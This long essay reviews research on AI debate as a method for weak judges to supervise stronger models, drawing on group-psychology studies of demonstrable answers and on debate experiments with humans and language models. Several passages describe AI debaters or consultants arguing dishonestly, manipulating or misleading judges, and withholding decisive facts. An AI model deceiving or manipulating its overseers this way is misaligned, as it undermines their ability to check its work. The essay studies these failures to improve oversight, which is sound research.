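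Judge accuracy can also overstate how well the judge supervises the agent. Suppose the agent chooses which answer to defend and the judge simply believes it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. The judge would therefore be over 90% accurate on those problems without supervising the agent at all. The agent score difference would be zero, because this judge gives probability 1 to whichever answer the agent defends, correct or not.

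The two measures agree in one case, when identical debaters make their statements simultaneously. The judge then reads the same exchange in both runs, so p_F is 1 − p_T and the agent score difference depends only on the probability she gives the true answer. This case can also be compared with the toy model, where a gap of 1 produces 76% correct verdicts. A judge who gives the true answer probability 0.76 produces an agent score difference of 1.15, but this matches the toy model only if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. The gap and the agent score difference are both zero when a debater scores as well by lying as by telling the truth, and negative when lying scores better.

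Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as judge. They reported the results using Brier scores instead of logarithms. Brier scores use squared errors and can't become infinite. On that scale, a debate that always left the judge certain of the truth would score 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

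The judge's scores correspond to an average probability of about 85% for the true answer after a debate and 81% with no help. The margin is slim, but the problems were easy enough that debate had little room to help. In consultancy, questioning the consultant apparently made the judge do worse, since a judge who read a single one-sided argument and asked no questions scored 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the questioning let the consultant manipulate the judge.

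The debaters that scored higher overall also showed a larger truthful advantage in debate, which is encouraging, but the test covered only five combinations of model and tools. The honest and dishonest agents were the same models following different instructions, and a model told to lie about a ball's price may not lie as well as one that has learned to lie. Lying can also win on individual questions even when honesty wins on average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could cause a catastrophe.

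### The charge of circularity

If we called algebra demonstrable only because correct answers win arguments about it, we couldn't use demonstrability to predict anything about debate or human groups.

Researchers can check each of the four conditions before any group meets, so they can judge whether an answer is demonstrable without knowing how groups do on the problem. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, they could ask people what they think the question means, work out whether the stated facts allow only one answer, show an explanation of the correct answer to people who got it wrong and count how many accept it, and ask people who got it right to write the explanation down.

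*The Task Space* comes closest to doing this on a large scale. Its researchers had 121 online workers rate 102 tasks from published experiments. Several of the rating questions came from Laughlin and Ellis, such as whether the problem contains enough information for a valid solution and whether other people would accept a solver's explanation "without contest". They then had 1,231 people do 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of those tasks and used it to predict how groups would perform on the other five, compared with the best of the same number of people working alone.

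Seven ratings related to demonstrable correctness, taken together, best predicted group performance, and groups did better on tasks with higher ratings. A rival model that sorted the tasks into traditional types predicted it no better than one that ignored the task. Among the creative tasks, groups beat the best individual at making words from given letters, where anyone can check whether a word exists, but not at writing advertisements, where they got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing.

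This answers the charge of circularity well, since the ratings didn't depend on how the groups performed, but it is less helpful for debate. The researchers combined the seven ratings, so the result doesn't show which of the four conditions matters most. They compared existing tasks instead of varying one feature at a time, and they measured how well groups performed, not whether a lone correct member persuaded the others. None of the questions covered how convincing the best wrong answer would be.

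An experiment by Trouche and colleagues did measure both sides in advance. They recorded people's justifications for right and wrong answers to the bat and ball and two similar puzzles, and picked some of each that matched in length and structure. Then 42 students in Paris solved the puzzles alone and read one justification for each. When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched in 45% of cases. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

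So one can measure the truthful advantage with single written arguments, before anybody debates anything. This particular result probably overstates it, though. Students who had already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents had seen through the 10-cent argument before they read it, which a neutral judge hasn't done. The wrong arguments also came from people who believed them. A better advance test for debate would show neutral judges the best false case that a strong model can produce. (Another would compare how often a critic finds real flaws with how often the judge accepts that they are real.)

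Explaining debate outcomes by the agent score difference is circular if researchers measure that difference in the same debates, because it then only restates the outcomes.

### Teams with uneven expertise

For many years there was no standard way to measure demonstrability. Bonner and colleagues (2022) developed a questionnaire for this in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*. Niccum (2022) describes the process in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*. The researchers wrote 42 statements, including one that everyone in the group understood its aim in the same way. About 200 people rated how well each statement fitted the four conditions, and the researchers kept the best 12. Another 200 or so people then used those 12 to rate a team project they had worked on.

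That last step is not an advance measurement. People whose project went well may remember more shared understanding than there was, so high scores could partly be a result of success. A simple fix is to hand out the questionnaire before the outcome is known. It would also need rewording for debate, because its questions are about the members' own group and don't cover an opponent.

Bonner and colleagues also argue that the original concept is poorly suited to ongoing teams whose members have different expertise and whose tasks are complex and have many parts. A laboratory group gets one puzzle with one answer, and any member might solve it. In a company, the engineer, the lawyer and the accountant may each know a part of the answer that the other two can't check. Bonner and colleagues therefore restated each condition more broadly.

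Their criticism applies more strongly to debate, because uneven expertise is the reason to hold a debate. A judge who has to decide whether a large program is safe faces hundreds of smaller questions. Only some will meet all four conditions, and a single label for the whole task would hide this.

Experts can sometimes get around the difference in knowledge. Niccum recalls the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of the rubber from the booster rockets' seals in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. The cold rubber stayed squashed, so it couldn't have sealed a joint on a cold day. Feynman needed expertise to choose what to test, but anyone could see the result. The onlookers still had to trust someone else that the seals were the right part to examine, and an equally vivid demonstration with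 some other part of the rocket might also have convinced them.

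## Shared standards and complete information

A good argument can't settle a question if people disagree about what would make an answer correct, or if nobody has the facts. Laughlin and Ellis's first two conditions rule out these cases.

### The same logic with a different subject

Logic should satisfy the first condition on any subject. Whether a conclusion follows from two premises depends only on the form of the argument, so a group should find validity as easy to demonstrate in an argument about abortion as in one about an uncontroversial subject. Massolo and Traversi tested this on Argentinian psychology students, who judged whether eight syllogisms were valid, first alone and then in a small group. In one study, 115 students judged syllogisms about ordinary facts. In the other, 111 students judged syllogisms of the same logical forms, but with conclusions for or against abortion, which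 Argentina had legalised in 2020 after heated debate.

Massolo and Traversi's figures don't support their conclusion well that "truth wins" best described the factual groups and the majority scheme the abortion groups. If the conclusion were right, it would be bad for debate, because a change of subject would have made a logical task behave like a matter of opinion.

The factual groups gave 192 answers, of which 150 were correct. Massolo and Traversi report that the "truth wins" rule matched 78.6% of the answers and the "truth-supported wins" rule matched 77.1%, which is 151 and 148 answers. Predicting that every group would be right would have matched 150.

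Even the three-answer lead of "truth wins" over "truth-supported wins" seems to come from how matches were counted. Groups with only one correct member were right just 27% of the time, so "truth-supported wins", which predicts that such groups fail, should have come out ahead. The published percentages are consistent if there were 11 such cases, three right and eight wrong, and if the eight failures were not counted as matches for "truth-supported wins". Counting them brings its total to 156 answers, or 81%, which is more than "truth wins" matches.

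The abortion groups gave 200 answers, 153 of them correct. Massolo and Traversi report that the majority scheme matched 48.4% of the correct answers and truth wins matched 20.9%. These percentages leave out the incorrect answers, so they can't be compared with the factual study's figures. The 20.9% is also puzzling, because at least one group member had started out right for all but five of the 153 correct answers, so truth wins should match 97% of them. Massolo and Traversi must have counted something narrower, perhaps only the cases in which a minority prevailed.

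The success rate of lone correct members is a more useful figure. They prevailed in 7 of 17 cases (41%) when the subject was abortion, and apparently in 3 of 11 on factual subjects. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that lone correct members did worse on the controversial subject.

The accuracy figures for each type of argument are also evidence against the idea that ideology replaced logic. In the abortion study, a conclusion is "believable" if it agrees with the student's own position.

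| Type of argument | Factual: alone → in groups | Abortion: alone → in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 83% → 98% | 66% → 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63% → 88% | 65% → 75% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 51% → 44% | 62% → 75% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 88% → 83% | 77% → 65% |

Discussion made the students better at rejecting bad arguments for their own side and worse at rejecting bad arguments for the other side. If they had stopped caring about logic and argued for their side, they should have become worse at rejecting bad arguments for it. Massolo and Traversi suggest, while calling the idea highly speculative, that members may have tried to convert one another instead of explaining the logic. But there was seldom anyone to convert, because 92% of the students supported abortion and 17 of the 25 groups had no members who opposed it.

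The factual study gives better evidence of trouble with the first condition. All the students had received an explanation of validity, with examples, yet the groups accepted more than half of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. Some members were presumably answering the question "Is this true?" while others were answering "Does this follow?" (The groups were also readier to say yes in general. They called about 65% of the arguments valid, compared with 52% for individuals, when half of them were. This accounts for part of their improvement on the valid ones.)

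A debater with the wrong answer could exploit the same confusion by arguing that a conclusion is true when the question is whether it follows from the premises. Stating the standard in the question would help, because the truthful debater could then point to it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who starts with the wrong answer may still share a standard with the truthful debater. For example, someone who thinks that homemade masks work as well as surgical ones may change her mind as soon as she sees a good laboratory test. The debater has little to offer a judge who holds the same belief but distrusts all such tests, because they don't share that standard.

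In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge recorded an answer and a confidence level, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite in each role.

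Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The abstract's figures of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics are the gaps between debate and consultancy, not the gains from debate, which were about 7 percentage points for both groups. The gaps differ because mainstream judges became 7.5 points less accurate after talking to a consultant, while sceptics became 5 points more accurate.

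The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, at 62% against 64%, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether she would be right on a particular claim. The judge's first answer to the claim is a better measure of prior belief for studying its effect. The published percentages and session counts are enough to calculate how often each side overturned that answer.

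| | Judge starts wrong and ends right | Judge starts right and ends wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Consultant who disagrees with the judge | 75% | 51% |

Judges changed their minds less often when an opponent was present, which protected correct beliefs well but also protected many mistakes. A truthful debater who faced a judge with the wrong answer lost more than half the time. When the judge was over 70% confident in the wrong answer, the truthful debater won only a third of the time. This may be partly because a claim that fools people at first sight probably also gives the false side more material to argue from.

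So most debate experiments, by using neutral judges, remove a real difficulty for the truthful debater. That difficulty doesn't seem to have come from sceptics rejecting scientific evidence, though, because they gained as much as everyone else from debates that relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals. These sceptics may have been unusually open-minded, because Rahman and colleagues selected their 68 judges from 650 candidates.

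The judges were overconfident even after a debate. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. On the usual scale, a judge who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debaters who know a judge's beliefs can exploit them. They gave AI judges human backgrounds and opinions. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's background and 77.3% when they didn't, so tailoring arguments to the judge did no visible harm. However, the debaters were not trained to win, and a trained debater might use the same information more effectively.

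In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change. Debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two topics and was larger for the COVID-19 claims. Carro and colleagues also ask judges about a related subtopic after the debate, to see whether a corrected belief carries over to it.

### Facts that nobody puts together

People who share a standard and have no prior opinion still need the facts. To study groups in which each member has only some of the facts, psychologists use a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the best answer only by combining what they know.

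*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four people must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide has blocked the trails, and the only shelter is a school without privacy. All four know this much, and on these facts North Hill looks like the worst choice.

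Each person also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking that truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

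Nobody starts with the right answer, so even the "truth wins" rule predicts that the group will fail. None of the four private facts is alarming by itself, so the person who knows about the river has no special reason to bring it up unless somebody mentions the dam.

Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. Both facts about the bridge come up 9% of the time, and all four private facts less than 1% of the time. Real people respond to one another, so the true odds should be better, but the shared facts start with a large advantage because more people can mention them.

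Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Their groups chose among candidates for student president and tended to pick the one the shared facts favoured, although the pooled facts favoured another. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu and colleagues found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everybody had all the facts.

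Stasser and Stewart (1992) tested whether groups solve a problem more often when they think it has a demonstrable answer. They gave groups a murder mystery with the crucial clues divided among the members. They told some groups that the clues were sufficient to identify the murderer and others that they might not be. The groups told that the clues were sufficient found the murderer more often. Perhaps a group that expects a proof keeps looking for missing clues, whereas a group that expects to make a judgment stops once its members agree. A debate judge might likewise ask questions for longer if she believes that one side can prove its case, but supervisors often won't know whether either side can.

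As a check, Li and colleagues gave the evacuation task and two others to human groups. The share of correct answers rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start got 60.4% right without any discussion, so discussion closed only about half of the gap caused by missing facts.

They then ran 65 such tasks on groups of AI agents, using 15 language models, most of them from 2025. The groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Part of this gap is by design. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. This selection doesn't fully explain why discussion did so little to close the gap.

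To find out, they made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, but had failed to mention them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew didn't fix this, bringing accuracy to only 47% on the three original tasks.

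A simple procedure worked much better. In two opening rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, before the agents decided. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for the three models that Li and colleagues tested. Telling one of the four agents to dissent was less reliable. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%.

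Debate removes part of this problem. If both debaters know all the facts, the one arguing for North Hill will mention the river and the dam, because those facts win the argument. But suppose only the debater arguing for West City knows about the dam. That debater has reason to keep quiet about it, and nobody else can bring it up. For debate, then, the second condition seems to require that each decisive fact be known to the side it helps, and that the judge be able to believe it.

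### Stories that the judge couldn't read

The best-known early experiments on debate dealt with that last requirement. They used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts, and gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't read in full. The models they tested are now far out of date, but the experiments' design still shapes how people think about debate.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges skim the story within a time limit and read one or two turns of argument. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues hid the story and let the debate run longer. This time debate helped, but because they changed both things, we can't tell which change mattered.

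"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" reports that judges were right in 84% of cases after human debates, compared with 74% after human consultancy. It estimates that the best accuracy a judge could hope for was 92.5%. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Even after a human debate, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. When a language model replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy, with judges right in 78% and 80% of cases respectively.

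Khan and colleagues got a much clearer result from AI debaters a few months later. Their debaters, based on GPT-4 Turbo, argued about stories of around 7,000 tokens (perhaps 5,000 words) in transcripts of at most 900 words. The accuracy of the judges was as follows:

| Help given to the judge | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
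| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The accuracy figure for humans who read the whole story comes from an earlier test on a less selective set of questions, so it is probably too low. Even so, human judges recovered most of the accuracy they had lost by not reading the story.

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model, which couldn't see the story either, to choose the most convincing version. They rated the debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use. In that system, a debater with a lead of d points should win with probability

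P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Each debater received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones, and the difference between them is a measure of the truthful advantage. The advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. In consultancy the opposite happened, and more persuasive consultants left judges less accurate.

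This is probably the most encouraging result of the period, because debate training teaches models to persuade. But the result may depend on a tool that both debaters had.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

Debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could quote the story. A program compared each quotation with the text and marked it verified if it matched exactly. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

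Without such a tool, the judge would be in much the same position as with the coin toss that only the debaters saw. Each verified quotation gives the judge a fact that only the debaters knew, which meets the second condition one sentence at a time.

The program guarantees only that quoted words are in the story, so a real quotation can still mislead the judge if other evidence is left out. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain was born on Mars, and she says in the story, "I have never set foot on Mars." She may be lying, but a consultant arguing that she was born elsewhere can quote the line and stop there. An opponent in a debate makes it harder to mislead the judge this way, because they can quote a later page on which the captain finds her childhood home in a Martian town.

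A single quotation can show that a story mentions something, but showing that it never does requires reading the whole story, an asymmetry like the one with prime numbers. A debater who falsely says "The text contains no sign that she has been to Mars" therefore risks losing to one quoted sentence. If the claim is true, the debater doesn't run that risk, and the claim becomes more credible each time the opponent fails to produce a counterexample.

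This could explain why persuasion and truth went together. If the story contains more and better evidence for the correct answer, then that answer's advantage will grow when both debaters search harder. The same may not happen when persuasive arguments don't have to rest on quotations.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator had answered correctly when given the story and unlimited time. The missing text was therefore almost the only thing keeping human judges from the right answer. A good search engine might also have helped them a great deal, so it is unclear how much of their success was due to argument.

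Michael and colleagues report results that point the same way, and they partly attribute their AI debaters' weaker performance to poor use of evidence. The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. These findings are suggestive, but the AI debaters may also have argued worse, and the difference in accuracy between human and AI debates was not statistically significant.

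One could separate the two by showing some judges a full debate and others only its quotations, in the same order but with the arguments removed. If both groups did equally well, the debaters would have helped by finding the right passages rather than by arguing about them. Choosing a passage does take some reasoning, since a debater has to see that the childhood home matters before quoting it. But the debater does that reasoning, and the judge only needs to read the quotation.

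Khan and colleagues acknowledge that greater access to information is only one way a future model may be stronger than its supervisor. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues addressed this point in 2024 in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested reading comprehension with a text hidden from the judge, and also mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model.

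Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with a judge who had no help, debate clearly did better when there was a hidden text, but had mixed results when there wasn't. This difference is partly due to the tasks themselves. A judge who can't see the story can do little but guess, as the 48% in Khan and colleagues' experiment shows, so almost any honest information will help. A judge who can see a mathematics problem may already get it right, in which case a clever false argument can only do harm. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study of code, logic and mathematics, looks for gains on problems of this kind.

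The hidden-text results are still relevant to real supervision. An engineer who must approve a million-line program is allowed to read every line, but she never will. Two debaters who can quote any line, with software to check the quotations, would show her the few lines that matter, much as they did with the stories. However, a line of code that quietly copies a password to another server may be harder to understand on its own than a sentence about a captain's childhood home.

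## Whether the judge can recognise the correct answer

A judge who has all the facts may still not see what follows from them. Laughlin and Ellis's third condition is that the listener can recognise a correct solution. Psychologists have tested this mostly with puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to explain.

### Four cards

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. They have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

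The correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The tempting answer is A and 4, the two kinds of card that the rule mentions. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) calls this answer the lure. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows anything behind an even number.

The explanation takes three sentences, so a group should need only one member who has it. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998) in which 70% to 80% of participants solved the task in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. For groups of five, "truth wins" would predict only 41% if each member has a 10% chance of solving the task, and 67% if each has a 20% chance. If the groups were about that size, some probably found the answer together even though no member had started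 with it.

### The same task in an online chat

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) reports much weaker results from 500 groups. Nearly all participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person chose cards alone, discussed the task in a text chat for around five minutes, and then submitted a new answer. The share of people with the right answer rose from 11% to 33%.

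When only one member of a group had the right answer, that member convinced at least one other person in only 35% of groups. "Truth wins" would require that member to convince everyone, every time. In 4% of all discussions, the group talked somebody out of a correct answer. This could happen only where somebody had started out right, which was the case in about a third of the groups in a sample of 100. If the same proportion held for all 500 groups, this happened in roughly one in eight of the discussions where somebody had started out right.

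Typing instead of talking may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Before the main study, Karadzhov and colleagues ran the same typed procedure with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, and the share with the right answer rose from 19% to 57%. Those groups wrote 39 messages per discussion, compared with 28 in the main study, and Karadzhov and colleagues think the volunteers were more dedicated.

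The procedure also didn't require the groups to agree. A member who disagreed could stop arguing and submit her own answer, and people seldom objected openly. Of 14,003 messages, Karadzhov and colleagues classified 2,048 as agreement and 111 as disagreement. Many people with the wrong answer may never have heard what was wrong with it, whereas an opponent in a debate would point out the error.

Guessing is another possibility, as it was on the multiple-choice tests. There are 15 ways to pick at least one of four cards, so someone choosing among them at random would be right about 7% of the time, not far below the 11% who answered correctly on their own.

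The results also depend on how researchers count silent members. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-examined 100 of the groups in order to compare them with simulated ones. Under one scoring rule, 11 groups ended up agreeing on the right cards and 13 on wrong ones, while the other 76 stayed divided. But this rule uses the last selection on record for every member, including the fifth or so who never posted a message. One silent member with an out-of-date answer is enough to make a group count as divided. Other rules give much higher figures:

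| Whose answers count | Groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 24% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted after the discussion | 52% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 57% |
| Every member, but only in groups where everyone posted | 51% |

The 11 to 13 split between right and wrong agreement applies only to the first rule, and it counts groups, whereas Moshman and Geil's 70% to 80% counts people. The fair comparison is therefore with the 33% of people who ended up with the right answer online. The gap is still large, and differences in motivation and in the pressure to agree probably explain much of it.

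Silent members matter less for debate, since a judge has to give a verdict. The 35% is more worrying, but it mixes two problems. Some correct members may have explained the answer to people who didn't follow, and others may have explained it badly or not at all. To test recognition by itself, researchers have to make sure the listener sees a correct argument.

### Reading one good argument

In Trouche and colleagues' bat-and-ball experiment, correct arguments persuaded people in 45% of cases and wrong arguments in none.

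They repeated the test online with 215 people and a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

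Only 19 of the 215 people gave the right answer with a valid reason. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched when they read a correct argument. Afterwards, 62 of the 65 could explain the answer properly, so they had understood it rather than just giving in.

Three follow-up experiments are more informative about debate. In one, participants read an argument for each side, as a judge does. All five who had started out right stayed right, and 21 of the 50 who had started out wrong switched to the right answer. This raised the share who were right from 9% to 47% (26 of 55). More than half still got the answer wrong, even though what they read included a complete proof.

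Another follow-up changed the question to whether a married person is looking at someone who is also married. "Cannot be determined" is now the correct answer, and the argument about Linda no longer works. Trouche and colleagues still showed people that argument, and it persuaded only one of the 26 who had the right answer. People were evidently responding to the argument's logic rather than how it sounded. The argument was not very likely to mislead them, though, because it was written for a different question and the correct answer was now also the intuitive one.

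The last follow-up checked whether the researchers had picked unusually good arguments. They drew five correct arguments at random from those written by earlier participants. Between 33% and 63% of people switched, depending on the argument, with an average of 49%. The differences between arguments could be due to chance, since few people read each one.

Across all these tests with written arguments, people who had the right answer to one of the original puzzles read an argument for the wrong answer 79 times, and nobody switched. Even if we treat the 79 cases as independent, the true rate of switching could be as high as 4%. More importantly, the false arguments again came from people who believed them, so this result is only weak evidence of how well people resist arguments designed to mislead them.

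### Talking it over

In the third experiment, Swiss students tried the puzzle about Linda alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that contained a correct member ended up right. In five of them, the correct member faced unanimous opposition, and in several groups that person wasn't the most confident. Three more groups found the answer even though no member had started with it.

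These figures leave out one group that rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. The group argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, because a widower, for example, might be neither. They followed the logic but disputed the premise, so the first condition failed, not the third.

Correct members always won in these groups, although a written argument convinced only about 40% of readers. In a group, a member who isn't convinced can say why and get an answer to that objection, which a printed argument can't provide. The groups also had to reach a consensus, so some members may have agreed without being convinced. Afterwards, each student tried two new puzzles with a similar structure, one of which really couldn't be determined. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 had accepted the right answer in their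 group but couldn't yet solve both new puzzles on their own.

In the fourth experiment, 151 French ten-year-olds worked on arithmetic puzzles. In one, Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. She has 76 books, not 77, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice. On this puzzle and one other, children with the right answer persuaded their group in 14 of 15 cases. On a third puzzle, they did so in only 8 of 13.

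In the third puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he gained? Many people say €10, reasoning that he made €10 on the first sale, lost it by paying €80 for a stamp he had just sold for €70, and then made €10 again. The right answer is €20, and the children who found it had good reasons, such as adding and subtracting the four amounts in order.

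Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could show why €20 was right but not why €10 was wrong. The argument for €10 is appealing because the seller trades the same stamp each time. They cite an earlier study of undergraduates in which the share giving the wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the seller dealt in two different objects. A listener who follows a proof of €20 but still sees nothing wrong with the argument for €10 finds both convincing and cannot choose between them.

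The truthful side in a debate therefore needs to explain the opponent's mistake as well as prove its own answer. Here it could do both by supposing the collector starts with €100. After each trade he has €40, €110, €30 and finally €120. The €80 purchase isn't a loss, because he gets a stamp that he then sells for €90.

### Being convinced and being told

If people who accept a correct argument understand it, they should be able to convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with the bat-and-ball problem and the Linda problem. They put 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups averaging 19 people. Students in six groups could talk to the people sitting around them, while those in the other six could only see their neighbours' answers.

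Seeing the answers didn't help people improve any faster than they had alone, but talking helped a great deal. The right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour even in groups where few students had started with it (2 of 14 in one group and 3 of 24 in another). Groups in which nobody had the right answer stayed wrong.

Claidière and colleagues then passed written arguments about Linda along chains of people online. Each person read the previous person's argument and wrote a new one for the next. The arguments were as convincing after eight steps as at the start. However, the researchers passed on only arguments that were complete and correct, so the chains couldn't show how often people garble an argument.

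Incomplete arguments, such as a bare statement that Linda's marital status makes no difference, changed the minds of 22% of people with the usual wrong answer, compared with 50% for complete arguments. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote out a complete one. So a truthful debater doesn't always have to spell out every step, but leaving steps out persuades fewer people.

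The most useful comparison for debate is between argument and authority. When Claidière and colleagues told people that 45 out of 50 others had given the right answer, nobody switched. When they announced that it was the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and when they added an argument, 78% did. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the bare announcement could give a valid reason for the answer. The other 15 had trusted the experimenters and would probably have believed a false announcement just as readily. Of the 40 people who accepted the answer after also seeing the argument, 25 could give a valid reason.

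A judge who trusts a debater in this way can reach a correct verdict without recognising anything.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in AI judges. Their judge could see the whole problem, unlike the judges in the experiments with hidden stories. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

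They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two labels,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the judge applied the label correctly, FP the number of times it applied the label wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have applied the label but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

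Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did some checking of its own in the cases it judged correctly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
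| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The improvement came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. After debate, judges in the three successful pairs approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than after consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. This pattern is good for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for bad work.

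In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one of the successes. The programming problem was to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a root, with a given number of points and a given total. To get the total, one counts each point together with everything below it, then adds up the counts. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge tried the program on the problem's sample inputs, found that it worked, and approved it.

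The critic pointed out that three points can't produce a total of 3. The smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a root with two points directly below it. The judge worked this out for itself, traced the program on that input and rejected the program. It could evidently have recognised the flaw earlier if it had known where to look.

### Why being better at checking wasn't enough

A common argument for using AI critics is that checking is easier than solving. Elasky and colleagues found this to be true of every debater they tested. The models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, but correctly judged whether a given solution worked 76% to 91% of the time. Two of the five pairs still gained nothing from debate.

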